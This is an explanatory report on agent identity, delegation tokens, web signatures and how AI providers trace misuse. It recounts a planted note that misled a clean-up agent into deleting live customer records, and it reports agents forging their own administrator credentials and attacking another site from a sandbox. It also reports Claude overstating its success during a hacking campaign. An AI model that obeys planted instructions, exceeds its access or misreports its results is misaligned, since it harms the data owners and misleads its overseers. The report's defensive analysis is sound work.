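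A valid token also doesn't prove that the chain is complete. OIDC-A requires only the identity of whoever delegated authority most recently, and makes the full chain optional. Under token exchange, the authorisation server decides whether a token includes both identities. A harness may also start several helper agents inside one program and let them all use the same token. The database would then record one agent, and only the harness's log could show which helper made the request.

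A token's signature is also trustworthy only while the signing key stays secret. Anyone who steals the key can create tokens that pass every check, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19 when they made themselves new administrator credentials.

### The confused deputy problem

A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone else has influenced what it does. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user who had no right to change those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the file.

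Agents are especially vulnerable because they receive both instructions and data as text and may confuse the two. The note in the customer file was not an authorized instruction, and the person who wrote it may not have had authority over the database either. But the clean-up agent had permission to delete customers, and after reading the note it deleted live records.

Delegated tokens prevent one version of this problem. Suppose an intern with read-only access to customer records asks an agent to delete one. An agent that uses a powerful service account could delete the record, because the database would check the account's permissions and not the intern's. If the agent must present a token limited to the intern's permissions, the database will refuse.

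The token would not have stopped the 400 deletions, because employee 214 was allowed to delete customers. The note's author doesn't appear in the token. To detect the problem, the company would have to track where the agent's inputs came from. It could, for example, require approval for any deletion the agent requests after reading text from an untrusted source.

Narrow permissions still limit how much harm a misled agent can do. South and colleagues argue that permissions on resources are a safety net because they hold even when someone tricks the model. An agent limited to 50 deletions could have deleted at most 50 live customers before someone checked its work, regardless of what the note contained. This is the strongest security argument for delegated tokens, but it depends on narrow limits, not on the names in the token.

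### NIST's project and the six-agency guidance

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible NIST project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM. Companies use SCIM to create and remove accounts across many systems, and could do the same for agents.

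Much of the paper consists of questions, several of which the invented company would need to answer. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether it should last for one task or longer. They ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. They also ask how to limit the damage after a planted instruction has succeeded, which is the confused deputy problem.

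NIST accepted comments until April 2. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk dated November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. If the project goes ahead, NIST intends to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The first phase would cover only agents inside organisations, where staff can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would have been little help to Hugging Face in July.

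*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the joint guidance that CISA and five other agencies published on May 1, 2026, also deals with identity. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. CISA's notice announcing the guidance (2026) also lists accountability gaps among the new dangers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) asks organisations to enforce strict privilege controls and strong identity management, and to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The guidance sets goals for organisations but does not create a new token format or login protocol.

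### MCP and the IETF drafts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth to control which agents may connect to a tool server. But the white paper noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how the tool server then logs in to another system on the agent's behalf. Many developers used their own methods for this. If the clean-up agent authenticated properly to an MCP server, which then deleted the customers through its own database account, the database would record only the MCP server. The company would have the same problem as with a shared account.

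The white paper also criticised how MCP let new programs register themselves. Any program could obtain credentials without showing which developer or organisation was behind it. This suited a network of many tools and agents but left no record linking a program to those responsible for it. One proposed alternative would have each program publish a description of itself at a web address that the server could check. This would link the program to whoever controlled that address, but would not identify a particular running copy of an agent.

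*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, addresses the more basic problem that systems don't represent actors consistently. One company's token may therefore contain a full delegation chain that another company's software can't interpret. The draft proposes fixed meanings for three identifiers, which represent the registered software, the person or organisation granting authority, and the actor using it. It would also label each actor's type, so that a receiving system could tell an AI agent from a person. McGuinness published it on April 30 as an individual proposal, which anyone can submit, so it does not yet have the IETF's endorsement. It expires on November 1, 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it.

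### Extending old standards or building new ones

Most of these proposals extend existing standards. South and colleagues would add two tokens to the user's ordinary OpenID Connect token. An agent token would describe the agent, and a delegation token, signed by the user, would link the agent to the user and state the limits of the delegation. They chose this approach because OAuth and OpenID Connect already have well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens.

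South and colleagues also consider *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that an agent can present without always going through one login provider. An agent could use one to prove that it is allowed to read medical data, without disclosing everything else about itself or its user. This protects privacy, but developers would have to rebuild much of what OpenID Connect already does for renewal and revocation. They expect a mix to be most practical, with the new credentials carried inside familiar tokens.

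*Provable Authority*, published in October 2026, proposes a new protocol that would check an agent's authority against the same versioned record that an organisation uses for its human staff. Before each transaction, it would set aside part of the agent's remaining allowance, then issue a single-use credential. Suppose two agents share a limit of 50 deletions and each requests 30 at the same time. If the server checked the requests separately, both might pass and the agents could delete 60 records. Setting aside the allowance first would prevent this.

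That is a weakness in systems that check each token separately, but the invented company could fix it by adding a counter to its authorisation server. The company controls both agents, the server and the database, so existing standards cover most of what it needs. Similarly, according to the white paper, current methods are adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation, and the main gaps are in work that crosses organisations, continues without the user present, or passes through several agents. The case for new protocols is stronger there, provided that enough organisations adopt the same one.

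Vendors may settle part of this before the standards bodies do. Microsoft, Okta and others have developed products that manage agents as separate identities, with approval and audit procedures similar to those for staff. The white paper warns that these products work poorly with one another, and that an agent might eventually need dozens of identities.

There is little evidence of how widely companies use any of this. Booth and colleagues ask companies what technology they have but give no adoption figures, and the 600 responses to their paper measure interest, not use. The OpenID Foundation (2026), answering a separate NIST request in March, described a gap between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have implemented. A company that buys an agent should therefore test it by running one harmless action and checking whether the receiving system's log shows both the agent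 and the employee it acted for.

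## Recognising agents across organisations and on the open web

A company can give its own agents delegated OAuth tokens because it controls both the agents and the systems they log in to. A public website has no such arrangement with most of its visitors. Suppose an agent places 300 orders at an online shop one night and cancels them all an hour later. The shop's server records the orders and cancellations, but staff may not know that an agent made them. The session history and instructions that would explain them are in the logs of whoever ran the agent.

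### Why network addresses and names are weak evidence

A web server usually receives two clues about a visitor. The *IP address* identifies the network connection the request came from, and the *User-Agent* is a line of text in which the visiting program names itself.

Any program can identify itself by any name. Even an honest agent may have a reason to use another program's name, according to the draft internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). An agent that works through the Chromium browser, for example, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

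An IP address is harder to fake, but it can point to the wrong party. Many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may have a bad reputation because of an earlier customer. Several people can share one address, and a person's address can change. An agent that runs on its user's own computer sends requests from the same address as the user.

Websites can also look for automated behaviour. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests closer monitoring of visitors who act faster than people usually do. It describes CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to tell people from programs, as unreliable. Even a perfect test would show only that the visitor was a program, not whose program it was.

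### How signed requests work

A *digital signature* is stronger evidence. Software creates two linked keys: a private key, which its owner keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures. HTTP Message Signatures is an existing standard for signing web requests. *Web Bot Auth* is a method of using it to identify automated visitors, which an IETF working group is developing. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and their September 2026 draft for the group describes these steps:

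1. The agent's provider creates the two keys and publishes the public key in a list on its website.
2. When the agent wants to visit a shop, its software signs the shop's domain name, the address of the key list, an identifier for the key, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, the details needed to check it, and the address of the key list.
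4. The shop's server fetches the key list over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The server finds the right key and checks the signature and the times. It can then log the provider's address with the request and apply the shop's rules for that provider.

The server also has to confirm that the key came from the list at the address the agent gave. Otherwise an attacker could sign with their own key while claiming to be a well-known provider. The provider would have no way to notice, because the server would never request the provider's key list.

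The minimum signature covers the shop's domain name but not the page or the action. Anyone who obtained a copy of the request could therefore reuse the signature for something else at the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and advise agents to sign the page and the type of request as well. An agent placing an order should also sign a hash of the order's contents. Otherwise, someone could use the signature from an order for one item to order fifty. The draft makes this optional because most automated visitors only read pages.

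### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed those parts of the request. If the address belongs to a well-known AI provider, the shop has good reason to believe the provider's software sent the request, and it knows whom to contact. If the address is unfamiliar, the shop can recognise the same visitor next time but may not know who operates it.

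The signature does not identify the user. Meunier and Major advise providers to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. Their draft also does not cover delegation. In one of their examples, Alice's agent visits a site through another company's remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

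It also does not establish what the agent is for. An agent can include a signed statement of its purpose, but the signature proves only that the agent made the statement. For the 300 orders, a valid signature would let the shop identify a provider, which would then have to search its own logs for the session and the user.

Most web requests have no signature, and a missing one doesn't show that a visitor is automated or hiding something. The draft also distinguishes an invalid signature from one that the server could not check, perhaps because the provider's website was down.

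Web Bot Auth is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Anyone else can leave requests unsigned or start again with a new address. Web Bot Auth would probably not have helped Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents launched their attack from the sandbox of an unknown third party, who had no reason to sign requests in OpenAI's name.

### What an agent's identifier should name

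"Agent" can mean a set of weights, a product, one running copy, or something that keeps its memory for months. An identifier for one of these may change while an identifier for another stays the same.

| What the identifier names | Someone copies the agent | The provider updates the model | Someone changes the prompt | The agent starts other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Both copies have the same identifier | The identifier changes | It stays the same | Helpers using the same model share it |
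| Configured product | Both copies have the same identifier | It changes if the provider numbers its versions | It changes if the prompt is part of the version | Helpers may be different products |
| Running instance | The copy gets a new identifier | The instance keeps its number, but its model version changes | It stays the same | Each helper gets its own |
| Persistent memory | Both copies claim the same past | It stays the same | It stays the same | Helpers may start without the memory |
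| Responsible organisation | It stays the same unless an outsider runs the copy | It stays the same | It stays the same | It stays the same if the organisation also runs the helpers |

Each identifier suits a different task. A version number helps a provider deal with a faulty update, and an instance number helps it stop a single agent. The shop needs the name of an organisation to seek compensation for the 300 orders.

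*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system. It defines an instance as an initial user and a history of interaction, roughly one chat session. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance, so a provider that replaced the underlying model would change only the system part.

They also consider what happens when someone copies an instance. If a user asks a chatbot to answer again and continues from both answers, the two conversations can act independently, so each gets a new identifier with a link to the original. A conversation that the user saves and reopens keeps its identifier. Providers can't detect every copy, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new session by hand.

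If an agent reads a planted instruction halfway through a session, its behaviour may change completely while its instance identifier stays the same. A clean record from the first hour would then do little to help a website predict the agent's behaviour in the second.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead proposes treating the program file as the agent's identity, with a cryptographic proof that nobody has substituted other code and a biometric link to the person operating it. This helps detect tampering, but a legitimate update would presumably create a new identity too, so websites would need a way to connect it to the old one.

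A comment sent to NIST (astral100, 2026), whose main author is an AI agent, argues that an agent's memories should move with its identity when it changes hosting company. It also treats a model that can only read a social network as a fundamentally different entity from the same model with permission to post, other tools and a lasting memory, even if both have the same identifier. An identifier that stays the same through every change helps people trace an agent's history, but it doesn't show what the agent can do now.

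The identity company SpruceID told NIST that it would keep a lasting identity tied to an organisation and issue permissions separately for each task. SpruceID sells products for this, but the separation makes sense for websites. If an agent gave a shop its organisation's name and an instance number that only the organisation could interpret, the shop could report "your agent 5521" without learning who the user was.

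### IDs, agent cards and registries

In the 2024 proposal, an ID contains an identifier and any other information that might help someone decide how to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the provider's safety documentation, a database of past incidents, and links to the agents that created this one or that it created.

A shared ID would help most when an agent causes trouble in several places. For example, a malfunctioning agent might spam discussion forums and overload search services. Each service can cancel its own token for the agent, but those tokens don't show that all the complaints are about the same agent. A shared ID would show this, and the provider could shut the agent down.

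An ID is only useful if it is hard to fake. Someone could alter an ID on its way to a website, invent one and attribute it to a real provider, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and signatures protect against the first two. To prevent the third, the provider has to bind the ID to each output. Chan and colleagues point to existing methods for doing this, which record the origin of photographs and other media.

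The 2025 paper adds *identity binding*, which links an agent to a legal person such as its user or a company. This is similar to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only under agreed conditions. A website could also create a separate *agent channel* and close it during an incident while people continued to use the normal site. Faster service or higher limits could encourage agents to use the channel.

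*Agent cards* are a simpler way to share information. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes a card as a file in which an operator lists its agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. A *registry* can list where to find operators' keys and cards. This would help a website find an agent's operator, but operators write their own cards, so a dishonest one could describe a scraper that copies whole websites as a shopping assistant.

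Somebody could check and approve the cards, but the approval's reliability would depend on the checker. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

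*Decentralised identifiers* (DIDs) are meant to work without relying on one registry or login company. A DID is a lasting identifier that leads to a document listing its owner's public keys. The social network Bluesky uses DIDs for its accounts. According to astral100, more than 40 autonomous agents have accounts on Bluesky's underlying system. An agent there can move to another hosting company and keep its DID.

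Developers on that system have also written a format in which the agent's account names its operator and the operator's account confirms it. Outsiders trust the claim only if both records exist, and either party can withdraw by deleting its record. This stops someone from falsely naming a well-known company as their agent's operator. The format doesn't reveal the legal person behind the operator's account, so it works best when people already know who that is.

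### Privacy, exclusion and false identities

Websites that use identifiers to recognise misbehaving agents can also use them to track well-behaved ones. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. If a personal assistant used one ID for months, companies that compared their records could learn a lot about its user's health, politics and spending. Advertisers, political campaigns or governments could then try to influence the assistant, and attackers could pick out valuable targets. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers.

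Web Bot Auth reduces some of these risks by identifying the provider instead of the user. Meunier and Major also recommend changing keys regularly, but this gives little protection from tracking because the address of the key list stays the same. The system gives the least privacy to people with the smallest operations. A large provider's address reveals very little about any one of its millions of users, but someone who runs an agent at home and signs with their own domain may be the only person using that address.

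Small developers could also lose access if websites accept only a short list of familiar companies. Signing itself is easy, since anyone who owns a website can publish keys. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could be locked out or forced to use a large provider. They suggest a free, automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt's service for website security certificates. They also recommend that services let in agents without IDs but limit how fast they can work.

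False identities could harm innocent people. If an attacker stole an agent's ID and used it to send spam, investigators might blame the agent's real user, who may not know how to show that the system was at fault. The 2024 paper therefore advises investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

Cancelling a stolen identity is slow when thousands of independent websites accept it. Web Bot Auth gives the provider no way to tell them that a key is no longer safe, so the provider can only remove the key from its list and wait for each website to fetch the list again. In the draft's example, websites may keep their copy for a day. If a website fetched the list a minute before the provider removed a stolen key, it could accept the thief's signatures for almost another day.

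A shorter period would shut out the thief sooner, but websites would have to fetch the list more often. The draft also tells them to keep their old copy if they can't reach the list, because otherwise a brief fault at the provider would make every website stop recognising the provider's agents.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

All these methods assume that an agent's operator wants websites to recognise it. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about an agent that Amazon says hid what it was. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed to pause this kind of shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the assistant disguised as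 an ordinary Chrome browser.

Amazon could see which customer's account the requests came from, but not whether the customer or Perplexity's Comet assistant was making them, which could matter if a customer denied having ordered something. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that the assistant created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity said Amazon was suing to keep Comet out because AI agents don't look at advertisements.

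On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of Amazon's store, finding strong evidence that they broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to such agents.

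The decision depended on how the assistant worked. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. It also thought that a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place.

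The ruling does not give agents a general right to disguise themselves. It was an early decision about whether Amazon was likely to win under computer-access laws, and contracts or other laws might still require an agent to identify itself. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says only that the ruling potentially gives developers "a measure of protection".

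Amazon then amended its lawsuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest decision, reported on December 1, the judge removed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

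Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting agents to declare themselves. A shop that knows which orders came from agents can limit their speed, investigate their mistakes and protect customers' accounts. But the shop can also block agents more easily, including when they threaten its advertising income. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from its store too, so the risk is real. Operators have little reason to declare their agents if doing so mainly gets the agents blocked. A duty to declare would probably work better if it gave some protection to agents that follow a customer's instructions and behave properly.

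### Technical problems and disputes over responsibility

Engineers can solve many of the remaining problems. They can sign an order's contents as well as the shop's name, warn websites faster about stolen keys, link an agent to its helpers when different providers run them, and make IDs easy to obtain for people who run their own agents. These improvements depend on enough companies adopting compatible methods, because websites can only use IDs they can read.

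Better software can't settle who has to act on the information. If the 300 orders carried a valid signature, the provider might find the session and the user within minutes, but Web Bot Auth doesn't oblige the provider to look for them, answer the shop, or stop the agent. Somebody also has to decide when the provider may reveal the user's name, and whether the shop needs a court order or just a private complaint.

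It may also be unclear who should pay for the cancelled orders. The user may have asked for only one item, a different company may have built the agent, and the provider may have supplied only the model. *AI Identity*, a review published in April 2026, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents and no technical standard covering delegation from beginning to end. General contract and consumer law may still apply, but the companies would do better to agree in advance on who answers complaints, how quickly, and who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

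## Tracing misuse to accounts and the people behind them

The provider behind the 300 orders could probably find the account and its user fairly easily if a customer's agent had malfunctioned. Tracing is much harder if someone misuses a model on purpose, because that person may have opened the account under a false name or stolen it.

### What the provider can see

A provider can usually read the prompts and outputs, unless it has agreed not to store them. It also knows which account sent each request, how the customer paid, and which network addresses the requests came from. It usually can't see the system the user is targeting. If a model writes a command and the user's computer runs it, the provider learns what happened only if the user's software sends the result back to the model.

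Even then, the transcript may be wrong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude often overstated its success during a hacking campaign, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. An investigator who counted break-ins from the transcripts alone would probably have counted too many.

Each provider also sees only its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a research platform that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, so neither provider could see the whole project. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits Anthropic's published findings with helping OpenAI link a propaganda operation stopped by Anthropic to a group OpenAI had stopped a year earlier.

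Misuse is hardest to trace when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because no provider is monitoring its use. Investigators then have to rely on records from the victim and from any companies whose servers or networks the person used.

### From a flagged session to a suspension

An investigation often starts when software flags a session. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Investigators also read an account's other sessions, because an attacker can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look legitimate.

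Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the signs were identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Investigators need several matches because thousands of strangers may use the same *VPN*, a service that hides a user's network address. OpenAI and Hugging Face also needed several matches in July.

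To find out who controls an account, investigators look for details that its users reveal about themselves. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind one propaganda campaign had ChatGPT write and edit their work reports. Russian operatives did the same in a campaign that OpenAI described on October 8. Such reports are useful evidence, but people exaggerate in them to impress their managers. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operatives asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

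The provider also has to decide when to suspend the accounts. Banning each one as soon as investigators find it limits the harm, but warns the operator while other accounts are still active. During the 2025 hacking campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, over ten days. With networks that resell access to Claude, it tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before acting against all of them. This difference seems right, because delay harms the victims of a break-in but mostly harms the provider when someone is copying its model's outputs.

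Banning accounts may not keep an operator out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the research platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

The provider should also warn the targets, whose names often appear in the prompts. It usually can't see their systems, so it should make clear in the warning whether anyone has confirmed a break-in or it has only seen an attempt.

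### Session, account, person and sponsor

"We know who did it" can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This session produced the harmful output | The provider's record of prompts, outputs and tool calls | The record may be incomplete |
| This account ran the session | The login or key that sent the requests | Someone may have stolen it |
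| This person or group controlled the account | Several independent details, such as payments, aliases, working files and other companies' records | The details may be false, or belong to a reseller |
| A state directed the group | Evidence of orders, employment or payment, often from outside the provider | The group may be criminals, contractors or volunteers with similar aims |

Stolen keys are the main reason not to assume an account's owner is the culprit. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only other people's keys. The activist's requests were mixed in with the real owners' requests, so an investigator who looked only at who owned the account would have blamed a victim. Before accusing the owner, the provider can check whether the addresses, working hours or kind of work suddenly changed, and ask the owner which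 requests were theirs.

Resellers also complicate tracing, because one account can carry requests from many people. One account that Anthropic investigated had produced a grant application for virus research, but it was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. An investigator who assumed that the account had one user would have attributed all the customers' work to one scientist.

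A person may honestly tell investigators that they used a particular model and be wrong, because even the product's name can be misleading. One group sold cheap access to "Claude" but gave customers a different model. Anthropic also says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI did the reverse, secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude.

Identifying a state sponsor is hardest, and companies don't always try. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts as "likely originating from China", which refers only to location. In October OpenAI traced another campaign to Iran. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that it looked like the work of a company running propaganda for a client, but OpenAI couldn't identify the company or the client.

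A provider sometimes learns details about the people misusing its models without learning much about who directed them. Anthropic found that two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates in Hunan, and that one was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The group collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic doesn't name an agency that directed it. For another group, Anthropic says only that its attribution is "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russia.

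Investigators once treated advanced skills as a sign that a state might be involved. Anthropic considers this sign unreliable now that AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a team of specialists.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's best-known attribution to a state concerns the 2025 hacking campaign. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002, short for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI. The operators got Claude's help by claiming they were testing defences for legitimate security firms. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because it went on for so long.

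Anthropic reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. The company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

It estimates from the speed, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At times Claude carried out several operations a second, which is good evidence of automation because no person types that fast. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so the person's share of the total time would be roughly 1 to 14%.

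However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the overall share, which depends on what counts as a unit of work. It could also see only the group's use of Claude, so the estimate would leave out any planning the operators did elsewhere and any hacking they did by hand.

There is even less evidence for the state sponsor. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without explaining why. It describes a well-funded, professional operation against valuable targets, with signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams. All of this fits a state agency, but some of it could also fit a contractor or a large criminal group. The published account contains no network addresses, domain names or samples of the attackers' software that other companies could compare with their own records.

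Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution in the 2025 account, as anyone who reads it can see. The National (2026) quotes an X user who made a similar complaint about Anthropic's September 2026 report, writing that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That post is anonymous and isn't an expert assessment.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, since publishing it could expose victims or help attackers avoid detection. It did share information with authorities, industry partners and some of the targets, who could have checked parts of the account. Its September 2026 report also partly answers the criticism by publishing domain names, network addresses and aliases for several other groups. In the same report, Anthropic calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the original wording, but doesn't explain the change.

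### Account networks that copy a model's outputs

Providers have also had to trace large networks of accounts used to copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills between models, and developers often use it on their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, and Fortune (2026) notes disagreement over which cases are theft and which are standard practice.

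In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A single request of this kind can look harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because similar requests arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

It named all three companies with "high confidence", and gave a partly different basis for each:

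- **DeepSeek:** request metadata (the technical details sent with each request) led to specific researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot:** the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** Anthropic used metadata and details of the company's infrastructure, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

This is a fuller explanation than the one Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, though Anthropic didn't publish the metadata. Links to named staff are strong evidence if Anthropic matched them correctly. The timing is weaker evidence, because many companies train and release models at around the same time.

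By September Anthropic was accusing seven companies, and it gave these numbers for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

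The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day. Moonshot's total is almost twice as large but averages about 250,000 a day if it covers all three months. Anthropic describes how the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, obtained outputs but gives no new count for them.

Shared networks make these numbers harder to assign to particular companies. Anthropic found that some accounts in the network Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Investigators have to attribute individual requests, because assigning whole accounts could blame one company for another's activity.

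The companies named have said little in public. According to TechInformed, none of the first three had responded when it published its article on the February accusations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July, before the more detailed accusations of September, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

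OpenAI made a related accusation on September 30. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found more than 15,000 users with related patterns of requests. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all the activity. This attribution leaves open whether Moonshot ordered the work. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection.

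On November 20 OpenAI again blamed people linked to Moonshot, and also named DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The accusations from Anthropic and OpenAI partly support each other, but their conclusions may not be fully independent, because both companies compete with the firms they accuse and they share information about these campaigns.

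### Finding one user behind a business account

Most business customers have an honest reason for hiding their users from the provider: they built a product on its model. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant, built on an OpenAI model, to 10,000 people. OpenAI receives all their requests through the company's account and can't tell one person from another. If one user keeps asking for help with dangerous chemistry, OpenAI may warn the company. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI may cut off the company's access to the model, and all 10,000 users would lose the assistant.

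OpenAI's solution is for companies that use its models to send a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each user, with every request. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises companies to make the code by hashing a username or e-mail address. If all the dangerous requests come from one code, OpenAI can block it without blocking the company's other users, and only the company needs to know whose code it is.

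Hashing an e-mail address hides a user's identity less well than it seems to, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The company can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation, or by giving each user a random code and keeping the record of which code belongs to which user private.

The identifiers are optional. If a company sends none, investigators have only one account with thousands of possible users. The same problem can arise with an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which connects developers to many providers' models. OpenRouter can forward a hashed identity for each user, but it warns that users without one all share a single identity, so a block on one of them can affect the developer's whole account.

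A blocked user may also open a new account with the company and get a new code, though OpenAI asks companies to prevent this. Visitors who haven't logged in may have only a session code, which changes with each visit. The system also depends on the company's honesty, because a reseller that wants to protect its customers could invent a new code for every request.

Mistakes are hard to correct because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. The company that issued the identifier could give a wrongly blocked user a new one, but OpenAI might see this as an attempt to evade the block.

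### Wrongful suspensions

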